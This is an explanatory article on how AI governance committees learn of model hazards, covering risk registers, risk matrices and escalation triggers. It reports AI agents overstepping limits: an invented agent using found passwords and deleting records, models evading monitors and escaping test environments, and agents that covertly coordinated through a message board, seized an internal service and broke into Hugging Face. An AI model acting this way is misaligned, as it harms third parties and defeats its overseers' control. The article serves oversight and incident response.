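# How to make sure every member of an AI governance committee knows a model's hazards

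## The people who decide about a model and the people who know its hazards

An AI governance committee is the group inside a company that approves, limits or stops the training, release or use of an AI model. It ranks below the board, the directors who oversee the company's executives. The committee's members are mostly executives, lawyers and risk managers, and few of them have tested the models they vote on. The specialists who have tested them include people who try to make a model misbehave, security engineers, and researchers who study how the model works. These specialists learn of a model's problems first but usually have no vote. A company can therefore approve a model that some of its employees know has a dangerous flaw, because the committee members who voted for it were unaware of the flaw.

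### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something about a model, or about the way people use it, that could cause harm. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, and the model sometimes leaves out a patient's drug allergy. That omission is a hazard even if it has not yet harmed a patient.

A risk is a hazard together with how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose the model leaves the patient's allergy out of one letter in 10,000, and the hospital sends 200 letters a day. The model then produces a faulty letter about every 50 days. If a pharmacist catches nine in ten of these, one reaches a family doctor roughly every 500 days, and the harm could range from a rash to death. The pharmacist's check cuts the risk to a tenth, but the hazard is unchanged because the model still leaves out allergies as often as before.

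*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers state the most risk they will accept as probability times severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would limit the probability of a described event, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. Aviation has had numerical limits for decades. The US regulator's limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. AI developers are far from this, and Campos and colleagues concede that it is still hard to link a model's test scores to a probability of harm.

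The distinction between hazards and risks matters because committees mostly vote on risks. Specialists mostly find hazards, and someone in between has to estimate the likelihood and severity, often by judgement. A committee that sees only "residual risk: medium" cannot tell which hazard it has accepted or who estimated the risk.

### From the tester to the board

In a company that develops models, a tester is usually the first to learn of a hazard. The tester might find, for example, that a model refuses to explain how to break into a water company's control system but complies when the request looks like a page from a repair manual. The safety or security team repeats the test, judges how serious the result is and works on a fix with the engineers who trained the model. An internal advisory group of senior safety, security, policy and legal staff considers what remains unfixed and recommends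 whether to go ahead, and executives make the decision. The board oversees the executives and learns of the flaw if someone includes it in the board's papers.

The governance committee is the advisory group where that group's approval is binding, and the executives where the group only advises. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposed job titles for the management part of the chain. Research leads would answer for the risks of their own projects, mid-level managers for a wider area, and a single executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer, for all of it. Schuett advises against splitting the top responsibility among several executives, because each would then carry less of it.

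Seats on AI governance committees tend to go to department heads. At G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, the governance board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, according to the company's framework as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In the framework, G42 commits to giving the board a report on the most advanced models' test results at least every six months. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a board member who relied only on a six-monthly report could vote on a model before reading anything about it.

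Most companies only deploy models that others have built. At a bank, for example, a project team picks a model and builds a tool for handling complaints. The risk function (risk managers, compliance staff, privacy lawyers) reviews the tool, a governance committee allows, restricts or refuses it, and the board gets a summary. The project team did not train the model and may never speak to anyone who tested it. For hazards in the model itself, the team and the committee may have little to rely on beyond the system card, a long document in which the developer reports its tests and the model's known problems.

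Many large companies have built AI governance into their existing risk and oversight structures, though unevenly. This finding comes from a report based on a survey of 130 executives and on group meetings, which Morrison (2026) summarises in *AI Governance*. At board level, the job most often goes to the audit committee, which also oversees the company's accounts, according to an analysis by the accounting firm EY reported in Corporate Compliance Insights (2025). Outsiders often cannot tell who has this job. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%, disclosed any board-level oversight of AI, though some of the rest surely have it.

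A developer's committee decides whether a training run may start, who gets access to the finished model and with what safeguards, and whether to withdraw a model already in use. A deployer's committee decides which uses to permit and where a person must check the output. Boards seldom vote on a single model, but they can replace a chief executive who keeps putting profit before safety, or block a partnership. They have little information for these decisions, because non-executive directors, who hold no management job in the company, work part-time and, as Schuett notes, depend heavily on what the executives choose to tell them.

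### Those who run, those who challenge and those who audit

Companies in banking, aviation and many other industries try to reduce that dependence by dividing risk work among three groups. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional association, promotes this arrangement as the Three Lines Model. The people who build and run a system form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk managers, compliance staff and similar experts form the second line, which helps the first manage risk and challenges how it does so. Internal auditors, the third line, check the work of both and report directly to the board. The IIA's *Statements of Position*, which include a version of the model revised in July 2026, are now written mainly for the board.

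In the hospital, the team that maintains the letter-writing tool runs it. The clinical risk office asks how often the letters leave out allergies and whether one pharmacist can catch nine in ten of these omissions. The auditor checks whether the risk office asked those questions and tells the board if it did not.

The arrangement appeals to a board because an auditor who does not answer to executives can still report a hazard that they play down. But it depends on the lines sharing information, and Schuett relays a criticism from research on banks that the challengers may not realise they see only what the builders show them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for internal audit but warns that senior management can capture it.

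In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, three quarters said their organisation followed the model. It is a sensible way to assign jobs, but Schuett could find no good study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence was on internal audit alone. For example, in a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the survey measured only perceived risk.

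In 2022 Schuett saw no public sign that research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted the three lines of defense, and thought labs of that size usually had no internal audit team. In 2025 Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks on developers still mostly covered narrow technical questions, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack. They found little evidence that anyone was checking the companies' own governance. Without an internal audit team or an outside check on governance, a board has no independent way to learn whether it is being told about a model's hazards.

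### How a known hazard fails to change a decision

In the hospital example, a tester notices the missing allergies in March, and the governance committee votes in May to extend the tool to every ward. Three quite different sequences of events could have led to that vote.

In one case, the members never heard of the problem because the tester told the project manager, who meant to fix it before anyone else needed to know. In another, they were told but did not understand. Page 40 of their papers reported that "99.99% of letters preserved all safety-critical fields", and everyone took this for good news. In a third, they understood the problem but went ahead because the old system's licence was about to expire and nobody wanted to pay for another year.

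These failures look identical from outside because the same tool goes live on the same date. An investigator needs the papers, the minutes and some frank interviews to tell them apart. Their remedies have little in common, though. Members who never heard about a hazard need an up-to-date record of hazards, rules on what must be reported up the chain, and a place on the distribution list. Members who heard without understanding need a better paper, time for questions and some check on what they took away. Sending them more pages would make things worse. For members who understood and did nothing, the remedy is to change their incentives and authority, or to set rules beforehand. Campos and colleagues, for example, would require a developer to halt development when its safeguards fall short of a level set in advance.

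Going ahead despite a known hazard isn't always a failure, either. A governance committee exists to accept some risks knowingly, and the hospital's old system may have lost more allergies than the new one. A committee that accepted a risk without realizing it is much harder to defend. The sections below therefore deal mainly with members who never heard of a hazard or who heard of it but did not understand it.

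Information about hazards can be lost on its way up through management without anyone lying. Campos and colleagues point to the incentive at each level to report good news, and warn that senior management may end up with only a small fraction of the information it needs. If each of four levels passed on four of every five bad findings, the top would hear of about two in five. Information may also fail to pass between departments. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a briefing for boards, warns that company-wide risks become harder to detect when each department keeps what it knows to itself. A security team may know that a model's filter is easy to bypass, and a product team may know that schoolchildren use the model, but the committee needs to consider both facts together.

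### What directors know about AI

Whether members would understand a hazard they heard about depends partly on what they already know. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) reports a survey of Norwegian board members, which a research centre at NHH Norwegian School of Economics ran between 22 January and 28 February 2026 and which drew 777 usable responses. Of the 648 who rated their own technical understanding of AI, 63% called it basic, limited or non-existent, and 9% called it very good. A third said their board had no AI expertise. More members reported having one colleague with deep expertise (about 12%) than having several (9%).

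Respondents chose to take part, and 57% of them use AI daily, so the typical Norwegian director probably knows less about AI than they do. However, nearly a third sat on the boards of charities, housing co-operatives and similar organisations, and respondents from large companies reported AI expertise more often (29%). Orgbrain, which sells board software with AI features, ran the survey jointly with the university. It has an interest in finding that boards want approved tools, but a less obvious one in how members rate themselves.

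Other surveys also found gaps in boards' knowledge of AI. The Conference Board, a US business research group, reported in April 2026 that 23% of 130 executives, largely from US public companies, considered their board highly fluent in AI, while a quarter rated its fluency low or nil. INSEAD Knowledge's *Adult Supervision* describes a survey of directors from 83 mostly large European and US firms, in which most respondents named their own AI literacy as a barrier to overseeing the technology. Many boards also don't discuss the subject formally. The Irish Times' *Confusion in business about looming State rules on AI* (2026) reported an Institute of Directors poll of 378 Irish directors and senior leaders, in which just under half of boards had discussed AI governance at a formal meeting in the past year.

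None of these surveys singles out the companies that build the most capable models, whose directors may well know more. General knowledge of AI only roughly indicates whether a director knows a particular model's hazards. A director who can explain how a language model predicts the next word may never have heard about the missing allergies. A retired nurse on the same board who couldn't explain this would understand the danger if someone described it in one plain sentence.

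### Why one expert is not enough

Putting one expert on the committee helps, but the decision still depends on people who don't know the model's hazards. On a committee of seven, it takes four votes to approve a release, and the expert has one. The other six may defer to the expert, or they may follow another confident member, such as the head of sales.

Even a committee that always defers to its experts has a problem, because experts are sometimes wrong. They may have helped build the system, or have grown used to a flaw they see every day. If no one else understands the hazard, no one else can question the hospital's assumption that a pharmacist will catch nine errors in ten at the end of a night shift. Experts also miss meetings, and one who attends nine in ten misses one decision in ten. When an expert takes another job, the remaining members may not know which hazards the expert knew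 about.

Legal responsibility doesn't depend on expertise either. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, companies that have signed must report the results of their risk assessments to the board or an equivalent body, which is responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. The code places this duty on the whole body, including members who couldn't follow the report to the end.

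To vote on a hazard, a committee member needs to be able to say what could go wrong and for whom, how likely and how bad the specialists think it is, what is in place to prevent it, and how sure the specialists are. This takes much less than following every test, which a general counsel can't do and shouldn't attempt. The best argument for relying on the expert is that committees exist to divide labour, and members can leave the test methods to the specialists. They can also leave them some of the details, such as the exact wording that gets past a safeguard, which a company may have good reason to keep from most of the committee.

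## Recording hazards in a risk register

Testers tend to report hazards in chat messages or the engineers' bug tracker, where committee members seldom look. A risk register is a permanent list of known hazards that records the evidence for each one, who is responsible for it and what the company is doing about it. Whoever writes the committee's briefing works from the register, so a hazard that is missing or unclear there will probably be missing or unclear in the briefing too.

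Other industries have kept such lists for decades, often calling them "hazard logs". Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), staff working on military equipment start the log at the beginning of a project, keep it current until the equipment leaves service, and record which safety decisions people took, when and why. The English health service has two standards on clinical risk, one for the makers of health software and one for the hospitals that use it. The hospital with the letter-writing tool would come under the second. Both standards need updating for AI. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that all 11 focus groups held in 2025 found gaps in the standards, including AI governance.

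*AI RMF Core* (2023), a common reference for AI in general, is part of a voluntary framework that NIST, the US standards institute, is now revising. It lists what an organisation should document about its AI risks but doesn't prescribe a format, so each company has to choose its own fields.

### One entry, field by field

In this invented example, a company sells an AI agent, a model that carries out office tasks on its own using a customer's email, files and software. In tests, the agent sometimes acts outside its permissions. It might find a colleague's password in a shared folder and use it to open an account the user never gave it access to.

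| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Agent uses passwords it finds in files to enter accounts the user has not opened to it |
| Who could be harmed, and how | Customers' staff, if it reads their private files; customers, if it deletes their records |
| Evidence and test conditions | 40 of 20,000 runs (200 office tasks, 100 runs each) in mock company accounts; February version of the model |
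| Likelihood | 0.2% of tasks (95% interval about 0.14% to 0.27%); about 2,000 events in a million tasks a month |
| Severity | 37 runs: read private data. 3 runs: deleted records |
| Safeguards | In place: a filter on logins, which stopped 36 of the 40 bad runs on replay. Planned: a locked store for passwords |
| Risk left after safeguards | About 200 events a month |
| Risk owner | Head of the agent product, by name |
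| Escalation trigger | More than 500 events a month after safeguards, or any deletion a customer cannot reverse |
| Last review | 9 March |
| Who has been told | Head of product, 2 March; security team, 4 March; governance committee, not yet |

The hazard field should describe one specific thing the model does. "Agent misbehaviour" would cover many hazards, and nobody could say when the engineers had fixed it. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that poorly defined hazards are hard to reorganise later, because every change to the log has to leave an audit trail.

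To record who could be harmed, somebody has to trace the hazard to its consequences. Military engineers write these steps out as an "accident sequence". In this case, the agent looks for a missing invoice, finds a password, logs in as the finance manager and deletes some records it takes for duplicates. A general counsel could follow that even before anyone rewrites the entry for non-specialists, and might ask why the folder held passwords at all.

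NIST wants organisations to document the test sets, measures and tools they used, test under conditions similar to real use, and note how far the results carry over to other conditions. The evidence entry in the register should also give the model's version, because without it a reader can't tell whether the results apply to the model the committee is about to vote on.

Likelihood needs a unit, such as per task or per month. If an agent breaks its permissions in 0.2% of tasks, a violation is unlikely in any one task but practically certain in a month of a million tasks. One rater could therefore mark the hazard "unlikely" and another "certain". The entry avoids this by giving both the rate and the expected number of events. It also splits severity in two, because an average over 40 runs would hide the three in which the agent deleted records.

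Readers of a summary can easily confuse existing safeguards with planned ones. The UK Ministry of Defence requires reports from its logs to separate the two, and advises staff to keep a hazard open until they have confirmed that every measure is complete. The locked password store therefore does not yet affect the estimate of 200 events. NIST asks developers to document the remaining risk for both the companies that acquire a system and its end users.

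Campos and colleagues want one person to be responsible for managing each risk, but the UK Ministry of Defence considers a single hazard owner unrealistic, because a designer, a trainer and a user may each have to provide a remedy. It assigns an owner to each safeguard instead. A company can do both. In this example, the head of product is responsible for the entry and a security engineer for the filter, so the committee knows whom to contact if the filter breaks.

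The escalation trigger works best as a number that the company sets before it sees the results. Campos and colleagues would pair a limit on how often the model misbehaves with a minimum for how well the safeguards must work. If the agent misbehaves 2,000 times a month before safeguards, and the ceiling is 500 incidents getting past the filter, the filter must stop at least 75% of them. If a new version misbehaved twice as often, the filter would have to stop 87.5%.

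A review date is useful only if certain events also trigger an earlier review. The UK Ministry of Defence has staff update the log after a relevant incident, a change to the design, procedure or operating environment, or new information about a known hazard. For an AI company, such changes would include every new model version and every new tool the agent can use.

The last field, which records who has been told about the hazard, matters most for a governance committee and is probably the easiest to leave out. NIST asks for clear lines of communication about risk, but a company can document those without knowing whether a given member has heard of a given hazard. The field should list names, dates and the figures each person received, because a member who was told "0.2%" in March may not know that a retest in April found 1%.

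### What the estimate of 200 events assumes

The filter stopped 36 of 40 bad runs, or 90%, which reduces 2,000 events a month to 200. The 95% interval on the original rate, which reflects chance variation in how many runs went wrong, is roughly 1,400 to 2,700 events a month before the filter and 140 to 270 after it.

That second range is too narrow, because the 90% comes from only 40 runs and has a 95% interval of about 76% to 97%. Even if the 0.2% were exactly right, between about 60 and 470 events a month could get through. If both rates were at the worst ends of their intervals, about 640 would get through, which is above the company's ceiling of 500.

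The total also doesn't show which kinds of events get past the filter. Three deletions in 20,000 runs correspond to 150 a month. If the filter catches deletions as often as it catches other events, about 15 a month remain. But if all three deletions were among the four runs that the filter missed, all 150 remain, and the entry is still "about 200 events a month".

The biggest assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose all 40 bad runs came from two of the 200 tasks, both involving shared folders, and the agent went wrong in 20 of the 100 runs of each. Such tasks made up 1% of the test. If they make up 5% of what customers ask for, the real rate is 1%, or 10,000 events a month before the filter. The interval of 0.14% to 0.27% doesn't account for this, because it assumes the 20,000 runs are independent samples of real work. The agent may also behave differently when it recognises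 a test. When the filter blocks one login, the agent may look for another way in, which a replay of old runs would miss.

A company can't remove these doubts before release, but it can write them beside the estimate and replace the estimate with counts from real use as soon as it has them. A committee member who sees "200 a month, if customers' tasks resemble our 200 test tasks" knows to ask how similar the tasks are.

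### How registers fail

A hazard can stay in a register for years without anyone dealing with it. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The military had paid the aircraft's original manufacturers to produce a safety case, a set of documents arguing that the aircraft was safe. The manufacturers left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary of the official inquiry reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among these.

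In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, the judge who led the inquiry recalled that officials signed off the supposedly finished safety case during a PowerPoint session (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had the most experience of fuel leaks, but they had no part in writing the safety case and very few knew it existed, so they could not correct it. The officials who approved it did not register how much of it was unfinished. A count of open and unclassified hazards on the first page might have helped them notice.

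Many registers also have entries without owners. Kutsch, Denyer and colleagues studied 21 information systems projects in 10 organisations, working backwards from risks that had led to significant events. In 16 of the 21 projects, the manager had stopped following the prescribed risk process before anyone carried out the planned responses. In most, the majority of the risks that staff had formally identified and assessed had no owner and went untreated.

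*Bridging the risk gap*, Cranfield University's summary of the research, reports that managers had identified 94% of the knowable risks behind critical incidents but did not actively manage 28% of the identified risks that they found familiar and credible. Recording risks was clearly not the main difficulty in these projects. Because the researchers began with risks that had caused trouble, they would have missed risks that managers handled well enough to prevent it, so the general rate of neglect is probably lower.

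Register entries also go out of date. AB magazine's *Keeping risk registers relevant* (2026) reports that companies typically review their registers once or twice a year, which is often enough for credit risks but not for a fault in a restaurant's chiller. It isn't often enough for AI models either, because a developer can release a major one between reviews. Outsiders may not notice that a register is out of date. Wild's *Risk management are you keeping up appearances* describes a project log that had owners and remedies for its risks and looked adequate, but nobody had added a new risk or changed an assessment, and many of the descriptions were generic.

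It is safer to keep a separate entry for each hazard and group the entries only for display. Committees dislike long lists, so someone may combine an agent's use of stolen passwords, its habit of sending emails twice and its spreadsheet errors into one entry, "agent reliability: medium". The three hazards then no longer appear in the register, although nobody chose to remove them. Without any grouping, however, minor hazards can get as much attention as severe ones. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases for treating trivial and catastrophic hazards alike in this way. It is also safer to follow the UK Ministry of Defence in closing entries with a written reason and never deleting them.

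When teams keep separate registers, one hazard can be split into several entries that look harmless. In the invented company, the safety team might record that the agent uses passwords it finds, the security team that customers leave passwords in shared folders, and the legal team that a contract makes the company liable for lost records. Each team could reasonably rate its own entry as minor. After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave recommended a single register for each type of aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence also wants a single log, which everyone with a genuine need can read and one administrator updates. An AI company may have to keep some details, such as a working attack, in a restricted file, but the shared register can still list the hazard and refer to that file.

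Finally, people may write entries mainly to satisfy an auditor. *When IT Risk Management Produces More Harm Than Good*, by Wiesche, Schermann and Krcmar, examines two organisations and discusses "mock bureaucracy", in which managers issue rules for their symbolic value and staff ignore them. Haddon-Cave found the same habit in military safety cases. Secretaries at outside consultancies had prepared some of these to a standard format. Audits missed this because auditors tended to check the process and not the substance. A better check would be to pick one entry, find the tester who did the work and ask them whether the entry is true.

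### Registers and the illusion of control

A company could in principle fix these failures of upkeep. *MIS and Illusions of Control* (Drummond, 2011) makes a deeper objection, that a register contains only part of the danger an organisation faces and managers come to mistake that part for the whole. Drummond argues that diligent use of a register may only make managers feel in control, although in theory it should almost eliminate unpleasant surprises. In the agent's case, a committee that has gone through all 60 entries might conclude that it has covered every hazard, even though the testers never tried the agent on a customer's payroll system.

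Drummond's paper, a discussion piece that draws on sociology and psychology, explains how registers could mislead managers but does not measure how often they do. The same journal issue carried several replies. Liu's *Mirage Or Implementation Pitfalls* (2011) defended registers as an effective tool. The title of Budzier's *The Risk of Risk Registers* (2011) emphasizes "managing discourse not tools", where "discourse" means how people talk about risk.

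An LSE blog post on risk management makes what may be the best case for keeping a risk register. People can't see a harm that hasn't happened yet, so they can act on it only once someone has represented it in some form. A company that gave up its register would still depend on representations of its hazards, but only those in a few specialists' heads and in old chat messages.

Saffin and Laryea (2012), in *The use of risk registers by project managers*, interviewed ten British construction project managers, most of whom considered the register essential. But many of them write registers as part of their job, and the interviews could not show whether projects with registers go better. Saffin and Laryea called for research on how far registers help to control risks.

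Kutsch and colleagues' findings support Liu somewhat more than Drummond, because the managers they studied had mostly stopped using the process rather than being falsely reassured by it. Drummond's warning applies more to people who see only a summary of the register, as most members of a governance committee do. An easy precaution is to list what nobody has tested next to what the testers found. NIST already asks organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure.

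### Likelihood and severity on a coloured grid

Committees often see the register as a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each hazard falls into a cell whose colour, from green to red, shows the size of the risk. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, pointed out that many organisations had adopted such grids and that national and international standards encouraged them, though little research had tested whether they improve decisions. Cox then examined the mathematics of the grids.

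One problem with a risk matrix is that each cell covers a range of frequencies and severities. In a version of the British health service's scale, the "medium" frequency band runs from 0.1% to just under 1%. An agent that exceeds its permissions in 0.1% of tasks and one that does so in 0.9% would both fall into this band, although at a million tasks a month the first would do so 1,000 times and the second 9,000 times. If the severity band also spans an almost tenfold range, two hazards in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in risk.

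A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. For example, the simplest matrix might have two bands for the yearly chance of a loss (below or above 50%) and two for its size (below or above £500,000). A hazard that is low on both counts as a low risk, and one that is high on only one counts as medium.

| Hazard | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
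| A | 35% | £400,000 | £140,000 | Low |
| B | 5% | £700,000 | £35,000 | Medium |

The matrix places B above A, although A's expected loss is four times as large. Both hazards lie on a line on which the chance falls as the loss grows (chance = 0.75 − loss, with the loss in millions of pounds). Every hazard on that line that is rated low has a higher expected loss than any rated medium. The matrix therefore ranks every such pair in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get half of them right on average. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless".

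The reversal depends on severe hazards being rarer than mild ones. This is common, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst outcomes. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the reversal in real data on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, yet the matrix correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones. The researchers produced a reversal only after adding four artificial data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. Loss of detail was a much worse problem in practice, since the risks rated low differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers would keep the matrix to inform decisions rather than drive them.

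Cox's argument also assumes that risks should be ranked by chance times loss. A small company that could survive a loss of £400,000 but not one of £700,000 might sensibly rank B first. It should then explain the ranking in words, because the committee can't tell from a colour whether it reflects a judgement about ruin or just where someone happened to draw the bands.

People who still use matrices mostly defend them as a way to get a group talking. Talbot (2018) replies to Cox that matrices produce timely results in a workshop and present complex data concisely, but admits that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings. All ten of Saffin and Laryea's project managers found colour helpful. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a debate in which oil industry practitioners defended matrices as good communication tools. Bratvold answered that the matrices' simplicity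 was an illusion and led to arbitrary decisions.

The defence is reasonable for a workshop, where the people who placed a hazard in a cell can explain why. It is weaker for a committee that sees only the finished grid, and weaker still when a score determines which hazards the committee sees. At Milton Keynes University Hospital, software automatically sends any risk graded 15 or above to a register that senior managers review. The health service usually calculates a grade by multiplying likelihood by severity, each scored from 1 to 5. A frequent hazard of middling severity therefore scores 15 (5 × 3) and goes to the register automatically. An unlikely hazard that could kill many people scores 10 (2 × 5), so it stays in the department unless someone there decides to raise it.

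## Deciding which findings go up, and how fast

The grading rule at Milton Keynes is an escalation trigger. Escalation means passing a finding to someone with more authority to act on it, and a trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, about which findings staff must escalate, to whom and how soon. The alternative is to let whoever sees the finding decide. Most organisations use both, and under either a hazard can fail to reach someone who can act on it.

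### From a signal to someone who can act

Escalation starts with a signal, such as an alert from monitoring software, an odd test result or a customer's complaint. Someone judges how serious it is, and then either that person or a rule determines who else hears about it. Finally, someone with authority stops the test, restricts the model or accepts the risk.

At the invented company whose agent uses passwords it finds, a tester might notice that the agent has deleted some records in a mock account, blame a quirk of the account, and repair the account. The tester would have done nothing unreasonable, but the head of product would first hear about deletions from an angry customer. Or the tester might see the danger but write to a manager who is on leave. Or the manager might read the message at once but have no power to halt a test that another department is running.

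Stopping a test is also much more urgent than informing a committee. An agent can do damage in minutes, so an engineer on call has to be able to stop it without asking anyone. A governance committee that meets once a month needs to hear about the finding before its next vote, or sooner if the finding undermines a vote it has already taken. A company can easily have rules for stopping tests but none for informing the committee. Its engineers then stop the test, fix the fault and start again, and the committee never learns that the model did something nobody thought it could do.

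### Judgement or a fixed trigger

The case for judgement is that specialists can recognise a danger that nobody foresaw, while a list of triggers covers only what its writers could imagine when they wrote it. Specialists can also tell when an alarming line in a log comes from a broken script.

But the person deciding whether to escalate often sees only one piece of the problem, and may have a deadline that depends on the answer. A decision not to escalate usually leaves no record, so nobody can check it later. An engineer who wakes a vice-president at 3 a.m. over a false alarm will also probably wait longer next time. If the rules required the call, the engineer has nothing to apologise for.

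Expected costs are also a reason to use fixed triggers. Suppose that pausing a test for a day costs £50,000, and that failing to stop a real break-in costs £20 million. If a pause would prevent the break-in, it is worth the cost whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds one in 400. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is £200,000, four times the cost of the pause, yet few people would call an alert serious if they thought it 99% likely to be harmless. The company can do this calculation beforehand and turn it into a rule, rather than rely on a tired engineer to do it when an alert comes in.

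A low threshold causes more false alarms. Suppose the company does a million test runs a month, and 20 of them contain something the executives would want to know. Its monitor catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. Staff get about 1,018 alerts, of which fewer than 2% are real. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes about 509 hours a month, enough work for three or four people.

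A more sensitive monitor might catch all 20 but wrongly flag one harmless run in 100. That would produce about 10,000 alerts, which would take about 5,000 hours to review. The company is unlikely to hire thirty more people to read them. If the same three or four people do it, they will have about three minutes for each alert and will soon start dismissing them on sight, so the executives may well hear about fewer real problems than they would with the first monitor.

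### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The steps included getting round safeguards, trying to evade monitors and leaving closed test environments.

The total includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Developers also do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. Mills cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 could not complete the task without escaping its test environment, and it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce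 3,000 attempts.

No committee can consider 30,000 incidents one at a time, which would take 500 hours at a minute each. A company could instead group them into perhaps 40 kinds and tell the committee when a new kind appears, when a familiar one becomes much more common, and when one has effects outside the test environment.

New kinds of findings need their own trigger for escalation, because severity scores tend to underrate them. When a model first does something unexpected, the behavior has usually harmed nobody, and the person scoring it doesn't know what it might lead to.

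### OpenAI and Hugging Face: who knew what

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, without some of the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes when its staff saw signs of trouble and how they responded.

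| Date (2026) | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not state whom the team told, if anyone |
| 27 June | Staff responding to a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
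| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline, then repaired and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the agents breaking into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
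| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | Responders found evidence linking the agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public |

Two groups of staff had found the message board before 5 July, one about 40 days earlier and the other eight days earlier. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or what it meant that agents were communicating, so they treated the incident as a damaged service. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board, but the agents had made another by 8 July.

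If those leaders had known that agents in separate tests had been passing each other notes for weeks, they would have had good reason to ask whether the agents would do it again. They might still have restarted the tests on 7 July, but they would have known about the hazard. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should have".

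The late May signal apparently did not reach the right people. On 27 June an alert did reach people whose job was to respond, but they judged that the test could continue. OpenAI has not explained that decision. Agents behaving like hackers may not have looked strange in a test of hacking. Staff checking for abnormal behavior could then have seen none, even though the agents were using a channel that nobody had meant to give them.

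Delay also did harm on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, in OpenAI's own systems. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face only about a week after it happened.

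All this concerns the people who led the incident response. OpenAI has not said in its published accounts whether its Safety Advisory Group or its board's safety committee knew of the message board, the alert of 27 June or the outage before the tests resumed. According to OpenAI, teams reported regularly to executives once they had grasped the scale of the incident, and the company's safety governance bodies later reviewed the investigation and the remedies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had e-mailed senior executives more general warnings about security months earlier.

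The outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), does not settle the question because it studied the agents rather than the managers, and only from 26 June to 13 July. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to this focus on the agents because it may lead investigators to overlook management's decisions. In November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had inquiries open, which may yet bring out e-mails and minutes. Until then, the incident is good evidence that knowledge can fail to pass between groups of staff in the same company, but not evidence of what the governance committee did or didn't know.

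### The remedies OpenAI announced

In August OpenAI announced that it was adding to its incident plan a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. Severity triggers will determine which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each severity level requires. The behaviours include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a rule, the team that saw the message board in late May would have had to report it, whether or not it was harmless.

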